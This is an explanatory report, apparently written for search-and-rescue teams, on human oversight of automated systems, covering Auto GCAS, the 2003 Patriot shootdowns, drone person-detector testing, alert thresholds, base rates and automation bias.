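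The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) goes further and takes the controls from a pilot. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that when the software on an F-16 fighter predicts an imminent crash into the ground, it levels the wings, pulls the aircraft up hard and then returns control. Earlier systems only sounded a warning, which doesn't help a pilot who has blacked out in a tight turn or lost track of which way is up. The aircraft would crash before such a pilot could approve the recovery.

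The designers of the ground collision avoidance system ranked three rules. The system must first do no harm, then stay out of the pilot's way, and only then avoid the ground, which is its purpose. This ranking determines what the software does when its data may be wrong. According to the FAA VAIL project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes open-source versions of the software, a system that can't verify its sensor readings switches itself off, because a mistaken manoeuvre could fly a healthy aircraft into the ground.

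To satisfy the second rule, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. This showed the designers how long the system had to wait so that pilots would not find its manoeuvre a nuisance. The "nuisance budget" is the time between that point and the last moment when the aircraft could still clear the ground. The system acts within this period, so an alert pilot has already had all the time they would normally use. Two arrows on the display move towards each other as the system gets closer to acting, and pilots can switch the whole system off.

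Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms did the most to win their trust. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an evaluation of a NASA design for light aircraft, measures nuisance as well as protection. It also counts a wrongly withheld intervention as a nuisance, so the system can't score well simply by not intervening.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with 12 saves and 13 surviving pilots. The manufacturer has an interest in a high number, but the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a similar, older count of 12 pilots saved since September 2014. The often-repeated figure of 98 per cent is the share of past crashes that the designers meant the system to prevent. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who trusts the system too much may fly more recklessly.

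Few decisions in a search are this narrow. A drone that climbs to avoid a cliff or lands before its battery fails does much the same job as Auto GCAS, and a team can test it in the same way. Deciding that a red patch is a person and sending a crew is a different kind of task, and its error rates vary with the light, the terrain and the colour of the person's jacket.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The Patriot system uses radar to detect and classify incoming objects. Hawley (2017), who worked on the system for 35 years as an army psychologist, explains its two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the launch, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

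The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew's equipment sent a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

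A person approved that launch, so the system had a human in the loop. But the army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew didn't have a full picture of the air traffic around them. They also hadn't received one of the two sets of identification codes. In the delay test, e1 was probably close to e0, because the crew had little besides the computer's label to judge by. Another minute watching the same symbol would have helped only because the aircraft was moving.

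*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators concluded that the aircraft's failed transponder led to the misidentification and that the Patriot crew had followed the existing rules. The British inquiry agreed that the transponder had failed, but it also blamed the firing rules and the very broad criteria in the Patriot computer. A crew can therefore follow every procedure and still have almost no chance of catching the error.

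After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April a supposed ballistic missile appeared. By Hawley's account, an officer at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile could then be stopped only by aborting it in flight. It hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. An army board thought the officer had enough evidence to abort the missile and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers that judgement hindsight.

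In the official summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet for a missile and grew more confident because the others agreed, and the centre then ordered the launch. The accounts conflict on whether anybody meant to fire. In Hawley's version, the veto lasted for the few moments of a missile's flight, and the person holding it may not have understood that he had started the launch. Three groups agreed in the official version, but their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

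The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called the Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic" and a poor match for this war. The protocol suited heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles while friendly aircraft made some 41,000 flights. With so many friendly flights, even a very low error rate could cause a disaster. The board recommended more operator control, although it judged the missile defence a substantial success, with eight of the nine interceptions confirmed and the ninth probable.

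After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each shot. This created a new risk because, as Hawley points out, a ballistic missile often arrives before such approval could. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the delay would have done.

One precaution a rescue team can copy directly from this is to rehearse what every control does in every mode. Otherwise, an operator who presses "resume" to release a waiting drone might also approve its next three detours without knowing it.

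### Drones that stop and wait

In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025) use two confidence thresholds to decide when a search drone should wait for a person. If the detector's score exceeds the higher threshold, the drone stops and waits for the operator to approve or reject the target. If the score exceeds only the lower one, the drone scans around the object while the operator gets an alert with a time limit. If a better view raises the score above the higher threshold, the drone waits for the operator. Otherwise, it dismisses the object and moves on.

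A drone that stops to hover keeps a strong candidate in view but searches no new ground. The simulated missions had six drones and lasted 20 minutes, for a total of 120 drone-minutes. Suppose three drones stop at the same moment and the operator needs a minute for each. They wait one, two and three minutes, which uses six drone-minutes, or 5 per cent of the total. If the operator is busy for five minutes first, the loss rises to 21 drone-minutes, or 17.5 per cent.

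Barr and colleagues did not measure how many targets were missed because of this waiting, but they found that operators who were slow to deal with malfunctioning drones tended to find fewer targets. Slow operators may have been worse at other things too. When the researchers added software that suggested what to do next, participants found 20 per cent more targets and covered about 26 per cent more ground, which is consistent with the operator's attention being what limited the search. The 40 participants were mostly technology workers and computer science students, so trained rescuers might do better.

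The weak alerts are more troubling because if the operator is busy and the second scan doesn't raise the score, the system drops the object without anyone having looked at it. It would be safer to save the picture and position for later review, as the CAIRN swarm does with long detours. For strong alerts, the drone could wait for perhaps a minute, then record the spot and carry on if the object is unlikely to move, but it should stay with someone drifting in a river.

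Even before teams added AI detectors, it was unclear whether drones saved time. In 2018 the drone manufacturer DJI, the European Emergency Number Association and the research firm Black Channel ran a randomised trial in Ireland and Wales. *Drone Efficacy Study* (Eyerman, Crispino and colleagues, 2018) reports 50 searches for a dummy casualty, an empty yellow and black rescue suit. Ground teams with a drone found it in 23 of 30 searches, and ground teams without one found it in 17 of 20. The pilots flew manually, and the report mentions no AI detector.

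In 19 paired comparisons, the drone teams were 191 seconds faster on average. DJI sells drones, but the report includes the caveat that the results varied too much to generalise, and the difference in success rates could easily be chance (p = 0.45). In an avalanche, saving three minutes could raise the chance of survival by about 10 percentage points in the steep part of the survival curve. For the lost hiker in mild weather, it adds only about a tenth of a point, so even a small real drop in the chance of finding him would outweigh the time saved.

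## Testing the detector and setting the alert threshold

To decide whether to act on an alert or wait while a person checks it, a team needs to know how often the detector is wrong. The team can only find that out by testing, and the test has to use the same alert threshold the team will use in flight, because the error rate depends on the threshold.

A detector gives a score between 0 and 1 to each patch of a photograph that might be a person. Suppose a photograph has patches with scores of 0.92, 0.71, 0.48, 0.35 and 0.20, and the missing person, half hidden by a rock, is the one with 0.35. With a threshold of 0.5, the operator gets two false alerts and none for the person. With a threshold of 0.3, she gets four alerts, including the one for the person. Lowering the threshold never removes an alert, so recall, the share of people the detector flags, cannot fall, but the operator has more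 false alarms to check.

DroneXL (2026) reports that Fire and Rescue NSW, an Australian fire service, deliberately keeps its alert threshold low, which means accepting more false alarms. In June 2026 its drone found two hikers who had lost their way at night in Kosciuszko National Park. Phillip Eberle, the inspector who oversaw the search, gave the example of an object that the software rates as 35 per cent likely to be human, which a pilot then flies over to check. This seems sensible, but one rescue can't show that the threshold is right. The hikers were awake and waving the red light of a phone, the drone carried an infrared camera, and the press coverage gives no hit rates or false-alarm counts.

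### Choosing the threshold before the flight

Researchers often pick the threshold with the highest F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. A rescue team seldom would, because missing a living person is usually far worse than checking a stone by mistake, so this threshold is probably too high for a search.

A team can instead start from the number of alerts its reviewers can check. Two reviewers working three hours each, at five seconds an alert, can check 4,320 alerts. If the team expects 8,000 photographs, they can check an average of 0.54 alerts per photograph. The team then runs the detector on test photographs and chooses the lowest threshold that produces no more than that average.

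The team should not change the threshold after setting it. During a search nobody knows where the missing person is, so there are no correct answers to adjust it against. If a coordinator raises it on Tuesday because the reviewers are overwhelmed, recall falls by an unknown amount, and Tuesday's zones are not searched to the same standard as Monday's. Reviewers who fall behind can instead start with the highest-scoring alerts and record where they stopped.

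### Recall in darkness, smoke and dust

Most published recall figures come from photographs taken in good daylight. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), two students at Flower Mound High School, measured recall in the conditions that often accompany a disaster. They used two public sets of aerial photographs. HERIDAL shows people in wild terrain from high up, and SARD shows actors playing lost or injured people from lower down.

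The researchers trained three detectors with quite different designs: Faster R-CNN, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR. They used the F1 score to set each detector's threshold on clear photographs, then kept it fixed afterwards. On the HERIDAL dataset, the thresholds were 0.99, 0.45 and 0.65 respectively, so each detector needs its own setting.

Then they altered the photographs to imitate nine conditions, each at three strengths. Including the unaltered photographs, this gave 168 combinations of detector, photographs and condition. The table shows the range of recall across the three detectors at the greatest strength.

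| Condition | Recall on HERIDAL | Recall on SARD |
|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 74.5–79.2% | 87.9–89.1% |
| Sun glare on water | 61.4–68.2% | 62.9–66.6% |
| Standing flood water | 32.6–47.2% | 45.9–49.5% |
| Smoke | 14.8–40.7% | 30.3–39.1% |
| Firelit haze | 8.6–40.1% | 9.9–40.7% |
| Muddy water | 2.4–16.3% | 7.4–19.1% |
| Dust | 7.1–10.4% | 5.0–16.0% |
| Rain | 0.3–5.6% | 77.8–85.5% |
| Motion blur | 0–0.3% | 32.9–47.8% |
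| Low light | 0% | 0% |

In the low-light test, the simulated camera received 4.47 stops less light. Each stop halves the light, so about 4.5 per cent remained, which the paper compares to a dim dusk. None of the detectors found anyone at that level. Even with a third of the light remaining, the best detector found 45 per cent of the people in HERIDAL, and RT-DETR found none.

In the darkest photographs, a lower threshold would have added almost nothing except false alarms. Vinaykumar and Kamasani also calculated average precision, which sums up a detector's performance across all possible thresholds, and in these photographs it never rose above 0.01. A lower threshold would have helped more in smoke. In the thickest smoke on HERIDAL, RT-DETR had a recall of 32 per cent but an average precision of 0.527. Average precision can't be higher than the best recall that any threshold would give,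 so some lower threshold would have found more than half of the people. A team that expects to work near wildfires could therefore choose and test a separate smoke threshold in advance, with a written rule for when to switch to it.

The rain figures look absurd because the simulated streaks and blur were scaled to the size of the photograph, and HERIDAL's photographs are much larger than SARD's. The blur was 100 pixels long on HERIDAL and 16 on SARD, although the people in both sets are mostly of similar size in pixels. The table therefore can't be used to judge whether a detector works in rain. It does show that a seller's figure for rain or blur applies only to the camera and height used in the test.

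On SARD, the strongest glare raised Faster R-CNN's false alarms from 33 to 655. A report that gave only recall would omit this increase.

All of these effects are artificial, applied one at a time and not matched to measurements from real disasters. A real camera may also compensate for fading light by keeping its shutter open longer, which brightens the picture but can blur it. In a check on 300 real night photographs taken by drones, one detector found 2 of the 759 people. That is close to the simulated result, but the photographs show lit city streets, which the detector had not been trained on. Without daytime photographs of the same streets, nobody can separate the effect of darkness from the effect of an unfamiliar place. The exact figures will not carry over to another team's drone, but relying on a daylight score to fly at dusk would be reckless.

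Training on darker photographs raised recall in the darkest test from zero to between 5.9 and 18.8 per cent. But the retrained YOLOv11 found only 4 of the 759 people in the real night photographs, and the retrained RT-DETR got noticeably worse in 17 of the 24 other altered conditions.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani propose that any report on such a detector should include five things, and a team can simply ask a seller for them:

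1. Recall in each named condition (night, smoke, dust, flood water and rain) at the one threshold that the team will use.
2. A measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, such as average precision, to show whether a lower threshold would help.
3. For rain and blur, the size of the photographs and the typical size of a person in them, both in pixels.
4. Precision in each condition as well as recall.
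5. For any claimed improvement, its effect in all the other conditions and on real photographs.

### Why nobody notices a miss

These detectors usually failed by no longer drawing a box around a person. The boxes they still drew mostly stayed on the person, except in blurred HERIDAL photographs. An operator can dismiss a box on a bush, but the absence of boxes doesn't show whether the hillside is empty or the detector has missed someone.

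Checking alerts more carefully can't reveal a person the detector missed, so someone needs another way to find out that the detector has stopped working. Darkness is easy to check for, since the drone can measure the light around it and warn the operator when the light falls below the level the team has tested.

The team can also check the detector against the searchers themselves, since some of them are in view of the camera on most flights and the team knows roughly where they were. If the detector flags only three of the ten teammates the drone photographed, the team learns before the flight ends that the detector is missing people. Flagging all ten would be weaker evidence that it works, because rescuers tend to stand up and wear bright jackets, which makes them easier to detect.

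### Testing in places the detector has not seen

A detector can score well on a test because some of the test images were also in its training set. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, found that 66 of the 103 test photographs in one release of HERIDAL were exact copies of training photographs. Splitting photographs taken seconds apart on the same flight between the training and test sets causes a milder version of the same problem. When Venkat and Anjali tested a small detector on thermal images from recordings kept entirely out of its training, recall fell from 32.7 to 12.3 per cent. They call that comparison exploratory, and part of the drop may have other causes.

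Their main test simulates a team taking its detector to a new valley. They used YOLO11n, a small standard detector, and chose its threshold at one location to allow either 0.5 or 1 false alarm per photograph. They then applied the same threshold at locations new to the detector, where it produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms as intended. The two reviewers who had planned six hours of work would need 10 to 20 hours, and the coordinator would find this out only after the search had begun.

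The researchers also tried adding a second, larger model on the ground. The first detector picks the 16 most promising places in each photograph and sends small cut-outs of them by radio, and the second model scores them again. With both thresholds set for 0.5 false alarms per photograph, recall rose from 44.9 to 53.7 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the gain runs from 2.4 to 12.5 percentage points, so some improvement is likely. However, about half of the gain came from a single location, and the researchers calculated the interval only after seeing the results. False alarms fell from 0.86 to 0.64 per photograph, but that drop could be due to chance.

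The second model can't find a person who isn't in one of the 16 places the first detector selects. Those places included the person in 71 per cent of cases, compared with 81 per cent when the researchers counted everything the first detector marked. The limit of 16, which someone chose to save radio capacity, therefore excludes one person in ten before the better model runs.

A smaller test in the same study matters most to a search planner. The researchers filmed a person in ordinary, earth-coloured clothes from 60 to 117 metres up. The person kept still, lying in the open, sitting by a tree or half under branches. The best version of YOLO11n ranked the person's location among its top 16 in at most 7.5 per cent of samples, and the researchers' own detector did so in at most 1 per cent. When the person wore a bright vest, YOLO11n succeeded in up to 95 per cent of samples from 60 metres and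 100 per cent from 90, but only 33 per cent from 117. For someone walking along bright gravel in red clothes, it succeeded in up to 92 per cent of frames from 117 metres.

The footage covers one site on two days, and height, posture and cover changed together, so we can't tell which of them caused the poor result. Venkat and Anjali also work for Numberz.ai, the company that paid for the research, though this result doesn't make their product look good. An unconscious hiker in a brown jacket is the kind of person a rescue team most needs to find, so a team should add clothing and posture to the five-item list for sellers.

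A team can measure this on the terrain where it searches. Gotovac, Zelenika and colleagues (2020), in *Visual-Based Person Detection for Search-and-Rescue with UAS*, staged 36 searches in the style of the Croatian mountain rescue service. They dressed volunteers like typical missing people, gave them GPS locators, placed them where such people tend to end up, and flew a drone over them at 50 metres. A small team could run a similar test in a weekend. The test should include shadows, dull clothes and people lying down, as well as plenty of photographs of empty ground to count false alarms.

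A weekend test gives only a rough estimate of recall. If the detector finds 15 of 20 volunteers, the measured recall is 75 per cent, but the true figure could easily lie between about 56 and 94 per cent. Even with the 337 people in HERIDAL's test photographs, the interval for YOLOv11's recall in *AegisBench* runs from 70 to 84 per cent. The weekend test is still useful, because a detector that finds only 2 of the 20 volunteers has clearly failed.

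### The search for Patricia Wu-Murad

Patricia Wu-Murad, a 60-year-old hiker, disappeared in the mountains of southern Nara, Japan, in April 2023. The police search lasted three days. Her family then brought in private teams, whose drones collected 98.9 gigabytes of photographs and video, and in May they asked researchers at Texas A&M University to help go through it.

Manzini and Murphy ran a detector they had trained on HERIDAL on 18,759 images, made up of photographs and two frames from each second of video (*Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*, 2023). It raised alerts in 1,377 of them. People reviewed all 1,377 and passed four to the search teams, but none led to the missing person. A second program, which looks for unusual colours, picked out 5,234 images, and the reviewers found nothing in those worth passing on. The family ended the search on 30 May.

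On HERIDAL's test photographs, the detector had a precision of 78.6 per cent and a recall of 84 per cent under one common scoring method, which put it behind the best published detectors. Under another method, which the researchers consider more suitable, precision was 82.8 per cent and recall 91.4 per cent, and its average precision was about level with the best. In the Japanese images it routinely missed members of the search team and marked branches, rocks and bushes as people. The researchers ran the HERIDAL test only after the search had ended, so nobody had its results when deciding how far to trust the alerts. The test also used a threshold of 0.5, while the search had used 0.6, so it did not measure the detector's performance at the setting the searchers used. Recall at 0.6 can't be higher and is probably somewhat lower.

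This doesn't prove that the detector missed Wu-Murad, because she may not appear in any of the images. *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (Murphy and Manzini, 2023) notes that the drones seem to have covered only a small part of the area, much of it steep and under dense forest. The teammates it missed are much better evidence of the detector's failures, since they were certainly in the images.

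Manzini and Murphy partly blame the training photographs. The people in them often wear clean, bright clothes and stand in the open, and some are holding the controller of the drone that is photographing them. Lost people are often muddy and tend to seek shelter. The Polish search of 2021 was a far easier case for a detector. According to *First Successful Rescue of a Lost Person Using the Human Detection System*, the camera pointed almost straight down, and Murphy and Manzini add that the man was in an open area in a normal posture.

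### Why almost every alert is false

A detector that performs as well in a search as it did in testing will still have far lower precision, because most search photographs have nobody in them. The share of photographs that contain a target is called the base rate.

Suppose a team takes N photographs and the missing person is visible in n of them. The detector has recall R and raises f false alarms per photograph. On average there are n × R true alerts and N × f false ones, so

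**precision = (n × R) / (n × R + N × f)**

ThePrint's *Why drones and AI can’t quickly find missing flood victims, yet* (2025), an article by robotics researchers who work on disasters, estimates that ten short flights produce over 8,000 photographs. The two-stage detector that Venkat and Anjali tested had a recall of 0.537 and raised 0.64 false alarms per photograph. If N is 8,000 and the person is visible in 4 photographs, this detector would produce about 2 true alerts (4 × 0.537) and 5,120 false ones (8,000 × 0.64), a precision of about 0.04 per cent.

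The detector is not at fault here. Their version of HERIDAL has 3,091 people in 1,582 photographs, an average of nearly two per photograph. With the same recall and the same false alarms, the detector's precision on that dataset is about 62 per cent. A seller could quote that figure in good faith to a team that will get 0.04 per cent.

An alert's 0.04 per cent chance of being correct is below even the 0.1 per cent that justified a short drone flight under the cost rule, so a person has to look at the picture first. Checking 5,122 alerts at five seconds each takes about 7 hours. Reading all 8,000 photographs in full would take 133 to 400 hours if each one takes one to three minutes, as ThePrint reports.

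The saving depends heavily on that reading time, which Gotovac and colleagues put much lower. They report that Croatian rescuers need 5 to 45 seconds per photograph, or 11 to 100 hours in total. At the fastest pace, the detector saves only about four hours, and someone who reads everything also sees the photographs in which the detector missed the person. A team should time its own reviewers before deciding that reading everything is impossible.

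People who check every photograph can also miss targets. In a trial by Gotovac and colleagues with 48 participants, people working without a detector spent about 30 seconds on each photograph and found 66 per cent of the targets. The detector alone marked 90 per cent, with many false alarms. When participants saw its marks, they worked faster but still found only 72 per cent, so a team has to test the reviewers and the detector together.

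The second column below shows how a lower threshold changes the example, using the results Venkat and Anjali got when they allowed one false alarm per photograph instead of 0.5.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 53.7% | 61.6% |
| False alarms per photograph | 0.64 | 1.15 |
| False alarms in 8,000 photographs | 5,120 | 9,200 |
| True alerts, on average | 2.1 | 2.5 |
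| Review time at five seconds each | 7.1 hours | 12.8 hours |
| Chance of at least one true alert, if misses are independent | 95% | 98% |
| Chance of at least one true alert, if all four photographs succeed or fail together | 54% | 62% |

The last two rows differ because they make different assumptions about the four photographs. If the detector's success in each photograph is independent of its success in the others, the chance that it misses the person in all four is 0.463⁴, or about 5 per cent, which leaves a 95 per cent chance of an alert. But the photographs show the same person in the same jacket under the same tree, probably from overlapping positions on one flight, so whatever hides her in one is likely to hide her in the others. At the extreme, four photographs give the same chance of an alert as one, 54 per cent. The true chance is probably somewhere in between, and a team that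 quotes the 95 per cent figure to a family may be badly wrong.

The calculation also depends on the optimistic assumptions that the detector works as well in the new place as it did in the test, and that a reviewer recognises a real person in five seconds after looking at thousands of stones. On the other hand, it counts each false alarm as a separate job, although one odd rock may set off alerts in several overlapping photographs, and software that grouped these alerts would reduce the work. The false-alarm rate also varies widely. At 0.64 per photograph, the 2,600 photographs from Monviso would have produced over 1,600 false alarms instead of dozens.

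The recall of 0.537 is far too high an estimate for the still person in earth-coloured clothes. If the detector had a 7.5 per cent chance in each photograph, four independent photographs would give a 27 per cent chance of at least one alert. The lower threshold adds 5.7 hours of reviewing for a gain of 2 to 8 percentage points in the table. That may be worthwhile if a dozen volunteers can review the photographs at home, but it is harder to justify if the same hours could go into a second flight at a better height.

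Success rates for whole missions can hide false alarms. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) simulated 255 missions in which drones looked for fires, oil spills and vehicle collisions. The system located the incident in 244 of them (95.7 per cent), but a mission counted as a success if a single reported picture showed the incident. The operator received a median of 37 pictures per mission. The median share of pictures that showed the incident ranged from 57 per cent for wildfires to 95 per cent for oil spills.

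Every one of those missions had an incident to find. Most flights in a real search pass over ground with no incident, where any picture the system reported would be a false alarm. In 6 of the 11 failures, a drone flew right over the incident and the software didn't report it. Sautenkov and colleagues also chose their thresholds on the same maps they used for the test, so results at a new place would probably be worse, as they were for YOLO11n.

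### Go or no-go

A team should decide before take-off in which conditions it will rely on the detector. "No-go" in the table below means that the detector must not be the main way of searching photographs taken in those conditions, and that a lack of alerts is not evidence that nobody is there. The drone may still be worth flying, and people may still examine its photographs themselves.

A thermal camera, the obvious choice for searching in the dark, needs its own test. Murphy and Manzini say that thermal cameras work best in the morning and evening, when people stand out more from the ground. Gotovac and colleagues consider them unsuitable for hot Mediterranean summers. Thermal cameras can also miss people in insulated clothing and people who have died, according to *Real-Time On-Drone Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection for Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2026). In the thermal test by Venkat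 and Anjali, YOLO11n found 54.5 per cent of the people in recordings that it hadn't trained on.

In forests, trees hide some of the ground from any camera that looks straight down. *Active Visual Perception* (2025) reports real-world experiments in which slanted views, chosen by software, showed more of the ground beneath the trees. But most detectors learn from photographs taken straight down, so a person may need to read those views. One strong result for forests, recounted by Venkat and Anjali, comes from Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber, who combined many thermal images from one flight path to blur away the leaves. On preset routes, their drone found 38 of 42 hidden people with one false alert. It flew at about 35 metres and one metre a second, and covered some six hectares in eight flights. That suits a small wood where the coordinator already has good reason to look, but would take a very long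 time on a whole mountainside.

The aim is to fly at a height where a person looks about as large as the people in the training photographs. In HERIDAL, a person fits in a box about 64 pixels wide on average. Doubling the height halves that width, but flying too low can be just as bad. On the footage from Venkat and Anjali, the same settings put the walker in the top 16 in 92 per cent of frames from 117 metres but only 4 per cent from 9 metres. In steep country, Murphy and Manzini recommend dividing the slope into roughly level steps and flying each at the same height above the ground, though they warn that this fails on cliffs.

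| Condition | Go | No-go | What to do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Daylight as bright as in the team's own tests, ideally around midday, when shadows are short | Dusk or night with an ordinary camera, or any light below the tested level | Use a thermal camera that the team has tested, or wait for morning if the casualty can |
| Smoke and dust | Thin haze in which the team has measured recall | Thick smoke, heavy dust, or haze that nobody has tested | Send ground teams if it is safe, and fly again when the air clears |
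| Canopy | Open ground, riverbeds, fields and wide tracks | Dense trees that hide the ground from above | Use ground teams and dogs, slanted views that people read, or slow thermal flights over small areas |
| Altitude | A height at which people appear about as large as in training, and which the team has tested | Any untested height, including a lower one, and slopes where the height above ground keeps changing | Fly the slope in level steps, and have people read the photographs of cliffs |

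A search has to pass all four rows, since a bright day doesn't help under thick trees. Until a team has tested on its own ground, it will have to judge what counts as "thin" haze or "dense" trees. It can keep a few sample photographs from those tests for the pilot to compare with the view on the screen.

Conditions also change during a flight. If the light falls below the limit after forty minutes, the detector can still process the photographs taken before then. The team should set the later ones aside for people to examine, or photograph that area again the next day.

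## Why people accept wrong alerts and miss what the system did not flag

Even a detector that has passed every test will make mistakes, and a team that keeps a person in the loop expects that person to catch them. Experiments in aviation and medicine have repeatedly found that people fail to catch many such mistakes, sometimes even with the correct answer on the screen.

### Bias, complacency and the two kinds of error

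Suppose a detector marks a stone in a photograph but misses a man lying under a tree nearby. A reviewer may report the stone as a person (a commission error) or overlook the man because the detector did not mark him (an omission error). Automation bias is part of the explanation only if the detector influenced the reviewer, since tired people also misread stones and overlook casualties without any software.

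Complacency means checking a system less than its error rate warrants, while automation bias means giving its output too much weight when reaching a conclusion. Complacency does no harm until the detector makes a mistake, so a complacent team can get good results for months. A log of what the reviewer opened and enlarged helps to separate the two. If she never looked under the tree where the system missed a person, complacency is the likelier explanation. If she enlarged the flagged stone, saw a stone's outline and still called it a person, she gave the flag too much weight.

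In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping problems in which attention plays a central role. They concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for someone's attention, and that both problems affect experts as well as beginners. Ethical Psychology (2026) summarises a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, which covered 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and research on computer use and found automation bias to be a robust effect.

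Wrong advice from automated systems had a moderate effect on clinicians. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) report in *Stuck on Suggestions* that clinicians gave up a correct judgement for the system's wrong one at rates of 6 to 11 per cent in the medical studies Goddard's group reviewed. They also cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26 per cent. That is a relative increase, so a clinician who would make 20 errors in 100 cases without advice would make about 25 with wrong advice.

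### An experiment with simulated flights

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. *Automation*, a report by Skitka to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail.

Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 of these events in a little over an hour. Half the students had an aid that announced the events and told them what to press, but it missed six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could have caught every mistake by looking at the right part of the screen.

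| What the aid did | Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with an automated aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. A later passage in the study's report implies 35 per cent instead of 41, which is still far above 3 per cent. Students with the aid also followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions.

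But the group with the aid did better overall. The abstract of the 1999 paper says that participants without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true of the 12 events the aid got wrong but not of the total in the NASA report. The aid prevented about 11 errors and caused about 6, so it would do more harm than good only if each error it caused was nearly twice as harmful as each one it prevented.

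### Three explanations for the errors

The joystick task needed constant attention, so the students may have taken the aid as a reason to stop watching the gauges. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's view that complacency appears when tasks compete for attention. But if all of that attention had moved to the joystick, the students with the aid should have tracked the target better. They didn't, so some of it may not have helped with any task.

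Another explanation is that people use the aid's message as a shortcut in place of checking. They may skip the other evidence, or look at it and discount it. Skitka tested this by giving 70 students a written scenario in which a computer indicated a fire in one aircraft engine and the gauges indicated a fire in the other. The students knew how reliable each source was. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), their average choice was 0.01, and they generally followed whichever source was more reliable. The bias toward the computer disappeared when students could see both sources and had no time pressure. This suggests that the students in the simulator had not looked at the other evidence, although choosing on paper is a much easier task than flying.

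Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor produced a different bias. People tended to side with the source that indicated a need for action over the one that implied nothing was wrong. In the reactor scenario, the average was 0.36 when the computer indicated a need for a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. Some commission errors may come from a preference for doing something, whether or not a machine suggests it. Every search alert prompts action, and the possibility that someone is dying makes it harder to reject.

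Feeling less responsible may also lead people to make these errors. In the simulator, the students who felt most strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. However, they answered the questionnaire afterwards, so some may have been explaining errors they knew they had made.

A second person could reduce errors by noticing what the first one misses. But if people err because they feel less responsible, a second person could also increase errors by giving each of them someone else to rely on. In a further experiment with 144 students, crews of two made about as many errors as people working alone. The two effects may have cancelled out, and the second crew member also had a sheet of multiplication problems to solve. Warning participants about both kinds of error reduced commissions but not omissions,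 which suggests their causes are not entirely the same.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied professional pilots in simulated flights. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. These pilots may have been more careful to begin with. Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected signs that had not been there. Similarly, a reviewer asked by a coordinator after a search whether she checked a photograph may sincerely give the wrong answer.

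At least for omissions, the best supported of the three explanations is that people do not look. Blind trust in the machine explains the simulator results less well than one might expect, because the students who used the aid underestimated it and still missed events it did not announce. The aid announced 94 per cent of events, but the students' average estimate was 81 per cent.

### Wrong suggestions on medical images

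Unlike a student with a joystick, a radiologist reading a scan has only one task, which is to look at the picture. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on the scale radiologists use to record how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, explains that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

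| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

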